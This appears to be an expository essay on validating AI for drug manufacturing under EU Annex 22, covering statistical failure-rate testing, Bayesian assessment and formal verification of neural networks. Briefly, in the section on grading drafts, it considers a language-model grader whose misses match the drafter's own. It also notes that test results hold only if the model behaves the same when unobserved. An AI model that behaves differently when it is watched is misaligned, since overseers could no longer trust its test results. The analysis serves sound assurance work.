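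The comparison works less well for the deviation drafter. An inspector gives one of two verdicts, and the factory can measure her performance by slipping known defective vials onto the line. A draft can be wrong in many ways, and somebody has to read it to find the errors. Managers also have long experience of how inspectors fail, for instance when they are tired or the defect is faint, but much less of how a language model fails. The model may also fail in the same way at every site that uses it.

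Drapeau thinks variable output is the lesser problem. He lists other parts of Annex 22 that a language model would struggle to meet. A manufacturer usually can't inspect the model's training data, so it can't prove that the data didn't include the test cases. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text, and may not describe how the model reached the answer. And the probability the model gives to a sentence doesn't measure whether the sentence is true.

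The first of these difficulties is probably the easiest to overcome. PIC/S lets manufacturers collect test data after training has finished, so the factory could test the drafter on incident records written after the supplier froze the model. The training data could not contain those records, though it may contain similar incidents. The other two difficulties are harder, and both would remain even if the model were perfectly repeatable. The critics are right that variable output is a weak reason for excluding language models, but the draft gives stronger reasons elsewhere.

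In its response to the consultation, the trade body ISPE (International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering, 2025) asked for the restriction to be removed. It proposed letting manufacturers use probabilistic models, including language models, in critical applications if they evaluate them rigorously and justify the risk. It also objected to sorting every use into "critical" or "non-critical" when the consultation draft doesn't define a "direct impact" on patients or products. That complaint is fair, because the deviation drafter is hard to place in either category. ISPE's suggested measures for generated text, which include relevance and logical consistency, are less convincing, because a generated report can be relevant and consistent but still leave out a batch.

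### The questions EMA put to experts

The European Medicines Agency has taken the objections seriously. In a May 2026 interview, Cell & Gene's *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the agency's working group of inspectors, said the drafting group's main task was to decide whether the text could shift its focus from whether a model is deterministic or probabilistic to how the model affects product quality and patient safety and how manufacturers can reduce the risks.

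EMA held its Annex 22 expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. Experts presented their views in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on the second. Academics and regulators were also invited, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from three industry associations as the leads for all six topics.

EMA also asked how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what validation should mean for a model that keeps learning. It asked the experts how to manage risk where a fault would be hard to detect but could seriously harm patients. Several questions concerned *guardrails*, the checks that developers place around a model. EMA wanted to know how reliably guardrails catch invented facts, what should happen when they fail, how much human oversight is still necessary, and how they can stay effective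 when the model changes. It also asked about guardrails that a supplier controls, and whether making a model safe could take so much effort that manufacturers should not use one.

None of the questions was about making a language model repeatable. EMA seems to have assumed that output would vary and asked what would make this acceptable, which fits the change of approach Cuddy described. Drapeau doubts that regulators would have spent two days on guardrails if they had no intention of reconsidering the exclusion, though he says this is his own reading.

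EMA expected the workshop to produce a report but does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. The exclusion in the 2025 draft is still the only wording manufacturers can plan by.

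## How much testing supports a claimed failure rate

If the EMA does allow models with variable output in critical work, manufacturers will have to show how often that output is unacceptable. The *failure probability* of a system is the chance that it gives an unacceptable output on one use, or in one hour, within its operating domain. Testers estimate it by running the system on randomly chosen cases from the domain and counting the failures. The estimate is never exact, so an assessor needs to know the highest failure probability that could plausibly have produced that count.

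### Testing defective vials

Suppose the vial classifier misses a share *p* of defective vials. It catches a randomly chosen defective vial with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The factory wants to show that *p* is at most 1 per cent. If *p* were 1 per cent, the classifier would catch 299 defective vials in a row only 4.95 per cent of the time, and a worse classifier would do so less often. A factory that tests 299 randomly chosen defective vials without a miss can therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its classifier misses no more than 1 per cent of defective vials.

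For other limits, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

The top of this fraction is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the bottom is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

The 95 per cent means that a classifier that misses more than 1 per cent has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. A classifier that has passed isn't necessarily 95 per cent likely to be good, because that also depends on how many bad classifiers people submit.

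The factory can allow a few misses if it tests more vials. With up to *k* misses allowed, the chance of passing is the sum of the chances of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* misses:

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* vials the classifier misses. The factory needs enough vials to bring this sum down to 0.05 when *p* is 0.01.

| Misses allowed | Defective vials needed | Chance of passing if it misses 0.5% | Chance of passing if it misses 0.1% |
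|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

All three tests are equally likely to reject a bad classifier, but the larger ones are less likely to reject a good one. A classifier that misses only half as many vials as the limit allows would fail the smallest test more than 75% of the time.

The factory has to choose one row before it starts testing. Suppose it instead tests 299 vials, extends the test to 473 after one miss, and extends it to 628 after a second. If it stops whenever the number of misses meets the pass mark for the row it has reached, a classifier that misses exactly 1 per cent passes about 9 per cent of the time instead of 5. PIC/S's requirement for an approved test plan prevents this, provided the plan states the number of vials as well as the pass mark.

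### Ten types of defect

A factory that wants the same assurance for each of ten defect types needs 2,990 defective vials. It doesn't need to raise the confidence level to make up for running ten tests, because the classifier has to pass all of them. A classifier that is bad at detecting glass particles still has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the particle test.

However, even a good classifier is likely to fail at least one of these tests. A classifier that misses 0.1 per cent of each defect type, a tenth of the permitted rate, has a 74 per cent chance of passing each zero-miss test but only a 5 per cent chance of passing all ten. Allowing two misses per type raises the chance of passing all ten to 77 per cent, but requires 6,280 defective vials.

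Collecting 299 examples of a rare defect may take years. At 20 defective vials per batch of 10,000, a type that makes up 1 per cent of defects turns up once in five batches. The factory would have to fill 1,495 batches, or almost 15 million vials, which would take nearly six years at five batches a week. Inspectors also have to find the examples, and they are likely to find the ones that are easier to spot.

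A technician could crack 299 vials in an afternoon, but the result would apply only to deliberately cracked vials. The factory would need some natural examples to show that the classifier responds to both kinds in the same way. It could also accept a weaker limit for rare defect types. Thirty natural examples without a miss support a limit of about 10 per cent on the miss rate, which may be tolerable for a stray fibre but not for glass in an injection.

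The same calculation works for the deviation drafter, although somebody has to check every draft. If the factory draws 299 incident records at random, generates one draft from each and finds no omitted batch, it can claim with 95 per cent confidence that at most 1 per cent of drafts omit a batch. This rate is an average over both the records and the model's random choices, so the claim holds even if the model can produce different drafts from the same record.

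### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation sets far lower limits. A function such as flight control may fail catastrophically no more than 10⁻⁹ times per hour, or once in a billion hours. If each hour counts as an independent trial, showing with 99 per cent confidence that a function meets this limit requires about 4.6 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 525 years to accumulate those hours.

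The limit is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years. They added that each aircraft is likely to have many systems this critical.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, looked for ways around the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software doesn't wear out, and the programs they had in mind either always or never handle a given input in a given state correctly. Failures look random because the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs and receives *K* inputs an hour, its chance of failing within *t* hours is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷᵗ. A flight-control program that receives ten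 inputs a second, and whose chance of failing in a ten-hour flight must not exceed 10⁻⁹, can therefore get only about three inputs in 10¹⁵ wrong.

Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, in order to shorten the test, can still require an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on a program that failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first bug was removed and 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On that trend, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years of testing to find.

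Testing faster than real time helps only systems that receive inputs infrequently. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that receives one input a day could reach the target in about 16 months, but a flight-control program already receives ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Someone must also check whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. By 2011, computers had become fast enough for very long simulated tests, but Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that the doubt is then about the simulator and whatever checks the answers.

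Engineers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of one program were run on a million test inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to some inputs being hard for everybody. Three neural networks trained on the same photographs have a more obvious reason to fail together, since all three could have learned to rely on the same feature of those photographs, such as the bench lamp.

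Independence is also very hard to test. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Instead of this calculation, DO-178C requires more development and checking work at higher assurance levels. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice doesn't guarantee an extremely reliable program, and that nobody had measured how often it produces one.

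Good practice can make it plausible that a small conventional program has no faults. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) think learned models are unlikely to be fault-free, because failures are too easy to find (*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*). A developer who cannot test a neural network enough to support a claimed failure rate therefore has less other evidence to rely on.

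### What earlier evidence can add

Testing is seldom the only evidence. A Bayesian assessor starts with a belief about the failure probability, based on what she already knows, and updates it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that the results alone support little confidence. If she starts with no information and the system runs for *t*₀ hours without failing, she should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, that is only an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

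A developer's record gives only limited support to a claim about its next system. If all *n* systems built with a method have met their targets, and the assessor knew nothing else beforehand, she should expect the next to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Ten successes give 92 per cent, which leaves an 8 per cent chance that the next system fails to meet its target.

A stronger starting belief can shorten a test considerably. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply *conservative Bayesian inference* to self-driving cars. An assessor states only what she can justify, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure probability is no higher than the developer's goal *g*. The method then considers every set of beliefs that fits this statement and uses the most pessimistic. For a test without failures, the confidence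 that the failure probability is within the limit *p* is

θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where θ is the starting confidence in the goal. In effect, the pessimist puts the remaining 10 per cent of her belief just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

If the factory is 90 per cent confident beforehand that the vial classifier misses at most 0.1 per cent of defects, the formula requires 83 defective vials, instead of 299, to reach 95 per cent confidence in the 1 per cent limit. If its starting confidence is only 10 per cent, it needs 569. For cars, Zhao and colleagues considered a claim that fatalities per mile are no higher than with human drivers. The conventional calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. Strong prior confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the distance to 69 million miles,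 while weak confidence raises it to 476 million.

The factory would have to justify its 90 per cent. A record of how similar classifiers performed in use would help, but few factories will have one. Good engineering analysis isn't enough by itself. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) describes the intensive analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong". The method also can't support a limit below the goal the assessor stated her belief about, however long the test runs without a failure.

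Moving to new conditions may cancel the benefit. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million good miles in one city. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the car will be no less safe in a second city, they calculate that it needs about 19 million more miles there. At 80 per cent confidence it needs about 170 million, more than twice the original requirement. The assessor had a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city, but for the second she has only her confidence that it will be no less safe there.

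Even a pessimistic calculation can be too optimistic if the data lack detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference until the monitor fails, but it can greatly change the assessment after one failure. In one example, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about 10¹³ further successes to regain her confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who knows only that something failed. Under weaker starting beliefs, no number of successes is enough. The factory should therefore record false rejections and missed defects separately.

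### Levy and Perl's statistical certificate

Levy and Perl want regulators to make a numerical failure limit a condition of approval. First, the authority fixes an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of disturbances, ε, that the system must withstand, such as camera noise or changes in wording. The developer then uses two statistical tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure probability. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than δ.

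The first stage would supply the figures that the AI Act leaves to providers. Levy and Perl argue that society should decide in public how much risk to accept, much as it does with speed limits. The second stage depends on how well the tools work.

The tool for single inputs comes from Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*. For a photograph of a cracked vial that the classifier gets right, it would work as follows:

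1. Generate perhaps 1,000 random variations of the photograph, none of which changes any pixel by more than ε.
2. Run the classifier on each and record the highest confidence it gives to a wrong answer, here "sound".
3. Check with a statistical test, the Anderson–Darling test, whether these scores follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and check again.
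4. Use the fitted curve to calculate how often a random variation would push the wrong answer over the threshold at which it wins.

Suppose the confidence in "sound" averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the system chooses "sound" when that confidence exceeds 0.50. This threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve puts the probability of choosing "sound" at about one in 3.5 million. The curve gives this estimate from a thousand samples, whereas simple counting would need millions to support it.

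The estimate goes so far beyond the data because it relies on the curve keeping its shape where there are no samples. If one variation in 10,000 hits a narrow weak spot and makes the classifier fail, there is a 90 per cent chance that all 1,000 samples will miss it. The scores could then look normal even though the estimate was about 350 times too low. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the method can miss such failures.

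gRoMA extends the estimate from one input to a whole category, such as "cracked". It draws a random set of labelled images from the category, runs RoMA on each one that the model classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then calculates a margin of error using *Hoeffding's inequality*. For *n* independent values between 0 and 1, this states that the chance of the average being wrong by more than *t* in a given direction is at most

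e^(−2*nt*²)

Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested the tool *gRoMA* on a network that sorts small pictures into ten categories, using 100 images for each. The scores ran from 99.52 per cent for cats and ships to 99.91 per cent for aeroplanes, with a margin of five percentage points. The margin is therefore at least ten times as large as the failure rates these scores imply. Even that margin depends on assuming that the scores stay within five standard deviations of their average, which the data suggest but don't guarantee. Without that assumption, Hoeffding's inequality allows a 61 per cent chance of a larger error for 100 values anywhere between 0 and 1. With it, Levy and colleagues got the chance below 0.16 per cent.

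The scores also leave out ordinary mistakes. The network classified 93.7 per cent of its test images correctly, and gRoMA ignores any image that the network gets wrong even without a disturbance. A crack detector that misses one crack in ten could still score 99.9 per cent if small disturbances rarely change its correct answers. gRoMA therefore measures stability, and a certificate based on it would need a separate accuracy test before anyone could read it as a failure rate.

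### How accurate the estimates are

*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with an exact method that repeatedly divides the range of inputs until each region is wholly safe or wholly unsafe, then adds up the unsafe regions. The exact method is a form of mathematical proof and becomes impractical as networks grow. On six small networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact answers. On five networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact method had not finished after 24 hours, so there were no exact answers to compare with RoMA's estimates.

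That is good accuracy for networks that fail often, and these six failed on between 11 and 95 per cent of inputs. But Levy and Perl want to certify a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. An error of one percentage point is ten million times that rate, and the comparison gives no evidence about failures that rare.

The method is harder to apply to language. Levy and colleagues tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, that label sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a normal distribution for 82 per cent of sentences with one version and 75 per cent with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after rescaling. The estimates still came within 0.2 percentage points of a count of every possible one-letter error, but the mathematical guarantee no longer applied.

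Levy and Perl suggest that developers whose scores are not normally distributed either count every case or redefine the disturbances until the scores become normal, for example by testing changes of wording instead of typing errors. The second option means choosing the operating domain to suit the statistical method. In this example, the certificate would not cover typing errors, which employees at the drug factory will keep making. The deviation drafter has a more basic problem because it writes paragraphs, so it has no runner-up label whose confidence RoMA could measure.

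Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake and a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They divide the permitted risk among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, weighting each by how often the car will encounter it. They describe no network or images and report no failure counts or other measurements. They say a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for 99 per cent confidence, but they don't give the result.

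The result rules the method out. The upper bound is the estimate plus the margin, so the margin can't exceed 10⁻⁹ even if the estimate is zero. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) to 0.01 with *t* = 10⁻⁹ gives

*n* = ln 100 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

Collecting enough images to use Hoeffding's inequality would be the developer's first task, and a computer that processed a million of them a second would then need about 73,000 years. The simple test without failures needs 4.6 × 10⁹ trials for the same claim, 500 million times fewer. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more trials because it allows for values that vary widely between 0 and 1, whereas outcomes vary little when the failure rate is near zero. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is "notoriously conservative".

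The units also differ, because the tools estimate a probability per disturbed image and the limit is per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if getting a single image wrong counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Using Hoeffding's inequality is feasible for a limit of 1 per cent, but still wasteful. At 95 per cent confidence, it requires almost 15,000 defective vials, while the zero-miss test requires 299.

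### What can invalidate a bound

Every calculation so far assumes that the test cases resemble the cases the system will meet. Any difference between the two is called *distribution shift*. Suppose the factory has shown that the classifier misses at most 0.5 per cent of defects under tested conditions, but 2 per cent of future defects will arise under conditions nobody tested. The classifier might miss all of those, so the factory can't claim an overall limit below about 2.5 per cent. More testing under the old conditions won't reduce the 2 per cent. To claim a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the developer would have to show that untested conditions arise in less than about one hour in a billion, or that the system is safe in them.

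The cases must also be independent. If one faulty machine cracked 15 vials in the same way, a classifier that catches one will probably catch the rest. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *r* is the correlation within groups. Three hundred cracked vials from 20 batches, with a correlation of 0.3, count as about 58 independent ones. If the classifier misses none of them, the test supports an upper limit on the miss rate of about 5 per cent instead of 1. Ten drafts from each of 30 incident records are not independent either.

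Salako and Muhammad let an assessor state how confident she is that successive test results are independent and include any doubt in the calculation. This is more honest than ignoring possible correlation, but she still needs evidence for the figure she states. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also takes a conservative Bayesian approach to the problem.

Repeated testing raises the chance of a lucky pass. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of the classifier, each of which misses exactly 1 per cent of defects, and tests every version on 299 fresh vials. The chance that at least one version passes is 64 per cent. If the team declares in advance that it will make up to 20 attempts, it can keep the overall risk at 5 per cent by requiring 597 vials without a miss each time. Reusing the same vials is worse, because no simple formula corrects for what the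 developers have learned about them.

Wrong labels limit what any number of tests can show. If three of the 299 "cracked" vials are only scratched, a perfect classifier will fail the zero-miss test. It is more dangerous when experts overlook a crack and label the vial "sound", because accepting that vial then counts as correct. A few wrong labels in 1,000 hardly affect a claimed failure rate of 10 per cent, but they make a claim of 0.1 per cent meaningless. Bensalem and colleagues add that when people disagree about the right label, training cannot remove all error.

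Sometimes testers can't observe whether a system acted correctly. If a car brakes and no collision follows, the braking may have been necessary or pointless. Salako and Muhammad propose that engineers reconstruct what would have happened if the car hadn't braked. That reconstruction depends on a model of how other drivers behave, and their calculation doesn't include the resulting uncertainty about whether each action was labelled correctly.

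The deviation drafter combines several of these problems, especially if the factory uses another language model to grade the drafts. If the grader detects only half of all omitted batches and approves 299 drafts in a row, the factory can claim only that the failure rate is below about 2 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. Even to support that claim, it would have to measure the grader's miss rate on drafts that people have checked.

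The grader's misses probably won't be random either. If both models overlook a batch whenever a record mentions it only in a footnote, the grader will approve the drafts that omit it. The factory could delete one batch from each of a set of good drafts and count how many deletions the grader notices, but deliberate omissions may be easier to spot than the drafter's own. People can check more directly by reading a random sample of the drafts the grader approved. To show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of those omit a batch, they would have to read 299 and find no omissions. The result applies to daily use only if the drafter behaves the same when nobody is testing it.

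## Mathematical proof of what a neural network will do

The factory has to infer how its classifier will treat the vials it hasn't tested, however many it tests. *Formal verification* removes the need for that inference within a stated range of inputs. An engineer specifies a property, such as "for every input in this range, the output stays below 1.5", and a program called a *verifier* tries to prove it from the network's parameters. The verifier finds a proof, finds an input that breaks the property (a *counterexample*), or stops without an answer.

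### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons. Each neuron applies the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output is

ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

and the engineer wants to prove that it never exceeds 1.5.

The method that needs the least computation is *bound propagation*, which carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Since *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The first neuron reaches 1 only when *x*₁ is 1 and *x*₂ is 0, and the second only when *x*₁ is 0 and *x*₂ is 1, so they cannot both reach 1 together. The method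 misses this because the ranges do not record that the two neurons share their inputs.

*Branching* recovers that information. If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the second neuron gives 0 and the first gives *x*₁ − *x*₂, which is at most 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives *x*₂ − *x*₁, so the output is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so the output never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

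Branching can double the number of cases with each neuron, so a network with 300 ReLU neurons could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice the verifier can skip most of them, because the bounds often show that a neuron's input stays positive, or stays negative, over the whole range of network inputs being checked. A narrower range makes the proof easier because fewer neurons need branching.

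Better bounds also reduce the branching. For *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. Using that line for both neurons gives

(*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 + (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, so the verifier completes the proof without splitting anything. In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real neurons add up from layer to layer, so the best verifiers use both lines and splitting.

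### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard example of early success in proofs about neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 prototype networks to replace a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with less than 3 megabytes of networks. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five inputs (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

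Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks with a verifier that put off splitting neurons into separate cases for as long as it could. It often had to split on only about a tenth of the neurons to settle the rest. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations where another aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days of computing, and the verifier ran out of time on the other four. For one network, the verifier found an input where the advice contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain it.

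Thirty-five networks violated a property stating that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. This was attributed to the networks' strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the behaviour was judged acceptable. That judgement may well be right, but a developer seeking approval would still have to correct the written property and prove the new version.

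The proofs also cover only the advice, not whether aircraft that follow it avoid each other. Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

They also showed that the general problem is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it, but no known method quickly finds one, or rules one out, for every network. Their proof converts any puzzle of a notoriously hard type into a ReLU network that has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would also be fast on all those puzzles. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't establish how hard it is to verify the networks people actually build.

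### What verifiers can prove now

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. ACAS Xu has become one of the easier tests. Three tools settled all 186 questions about it, with less than two minutes allowed for each, including a property that Katz and colleagues could not settle. The competition also included 100 networks built from the kind of puzzle used in the NP-completeness proof, and four tools settled all of those.

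The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94 per cent. Its results on some of the sets were:

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Photographs, VGG16 network | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small pictures, 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
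| Small pictures, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The winning tool proved every property in the set for VGG16, a network with more than 13 million neurons. Levy and Perl's claim that formal verification is intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons is therefore out of date. They are still right that a verifier of this kind needs the network's parameters, which the supplier of a commercial model may refuse to hand over.

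A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are tiny, but they use the same kind of arithmetic as language models, which is harder to bound than ReLU. The winner left 77 of 200 questions unresolved. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is hard to interpret because the set's designers had removed the questions with easily found counterexamples, leaving few that could expose a false proof. The organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets.

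A question can also be settled by showing that the network lacks the property the developer wanted to prove. The winner settled 80 per cent of the traffic-sign questions, all by finding a small change to the picture that broke the property. A factory also shouldn't expect a 94 per cent success rate on its own questions, because the main track contains only sets that at least half the participants voted for.

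Developers can train a network so that its behaviour is easier to prove, but this makes it less accurate. One network in the competition sorts small pictures into ten categories and gets 83.5 per cent right. For 66 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could also prove that the answer stays right if every pixel value changes by up to two levels out of 255. For changes of up to eight levels, a network of the same design gets 57 per cent of the pictures right, and the answer can be proved to stay right for 35 per cent. A vial classifier with those figures would be useless, although classifying vials against a fixed background is probably easier.

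An assessor also has to consider whether the verifier itself is correct. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers, and the winner gave one. Rounding is one source of error. Many verifiers model the network with exact arithmetic, but the computer beside the conveyor rounds numbers, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold for the installed system.

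Counterexamples are easy to check, but a claimed proof has to be taken on trust unless the verifier writes out its steps for another program to check. The organisers hope to require verifiers to do this eventually, which would also make it less important who wrote them. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months. Vibecheck gave no incorrect answers.

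### Writing down the property

The main obstacle for the vial classifier is specifying what to prove, and faster verifiers won't remove it. An engineer can state exactly, for example, that the answer for a particular photograph of a cracked vial remains "defective" if every pixel value changes by up to one level. Even for a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, that covers more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, far more than anyone could test. But they all look the same to a person, showing one vial with one crack, and shifting that crack sideways by a single pixel would usually produce a picture outside the range. The proof is therefore strong evidence that the classifier tolerates electronic noise in that photograph, but no evidence that it will recognise the next crack.

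The factory wants to prove that the classifier detects every cracked vial. To do that, somebody would have to define, in terms of pixel values, which pictures show a cracked vial. As Adelard argued, engineers use AI where they can't write such a definition. ACAS Xu was better suited to proof because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so a range of inputs describes a situation that a pilot would recognise.

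Collins Aerospace's networks for predicting the remaining life of an aircraft part suit proof for the same reason. Their inputs are sensor readings, and engineers can require the estimate to stay in an expected range for given readings, or to move in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 per cent. Engineers at the drug factory could similarly prove that a verdict stays the same under any uniform brightening or dimming of up to 10 per cent. Only one quantity varies in that proof, but an ageing lamp may dim unevenly, which the proof would not cover.

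Proofs can also cover ranges of camera movement, but these ranges are very small. One set of properties in the competition covers cameras that move by a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a four-thousandth of a degree, and a conveyor could easily shake a camera more than that. The winner proved 93 of the set's 100 properties.

A more ambitious approach joins the classifier to a generator, a second network that draws pictures from a few controls. In one competition set, the generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier covers every picture the generator can draw within a range of settings. For vials, the controls might be the length, position and width of a crack. "The classifier rejects every crack from 1 to 5 mm long that the generator can draw" is a formal property. The factory would still need to validate the generator against real vials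 to find out whether it draws cracks the way glass really breaks.

### Attempts on language models

Text makes the range of inputs much harder to handle. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every one. A proof is practical only if the permitted inputs have a compact formal description, such as a grammar. A deviation form made up of menus and numbers would have such a description, unlike an incident record in free text.

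Recent work proves much narrower things. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, before processing it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the effects of slight changes to those numbers could spread through GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters. The changes are mostly limited to 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token, which is too small to include any actual change of wording, even a single typing error.

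Their results for the whole network are also weaker than a full proof, because part of the calculation relies on an error they estimated by sampling and then doubled for safety. They looked for counterexamples in 450 cases and found none, which is reassuring but still test evidence.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used a range that does include real changes of wording, because it covers all the synonyms of each word. They concede that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", and they work on one layer at a time. They prove how far the result of a simplified stand-in network, which researchers use to interpret a layer, can differ from what it is supposed to reproduce. This bound could help someone decide whether to trust an interpretation, but it does not limit what the model writes.

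They also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21 per cent of cases. A property requiring the same next token for every synonym would therefore often be false, and better verifiers would not change that. It would also be the wrong property for the deviation drafter, which has to name every affected batch but can use any wording. Which batches an incident affected depends on what happened in the cold store, and the text doesn't always include that information.

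The competition includes a more modest use of proof with language. A language model turns a sentence into numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 parameters uses them to decide, for instance, whether the sentence is a medical question. For each test sentence, the designers generated paraphrases and asked whether the small network gives the same answer throughout a box containing the numbers for all of them. The winner settled all 1,080 cases, proving that the answer stays the same in 418 and finding counterexamples in 662. Some counterexamples may not correspond to any real sentence, because the box includes points between the paraphrases. An employee's own wording may also fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

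*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead tries to bound the probability of rare unsafe outputs, which raises the same questions about sampling as any claimed failure rate.

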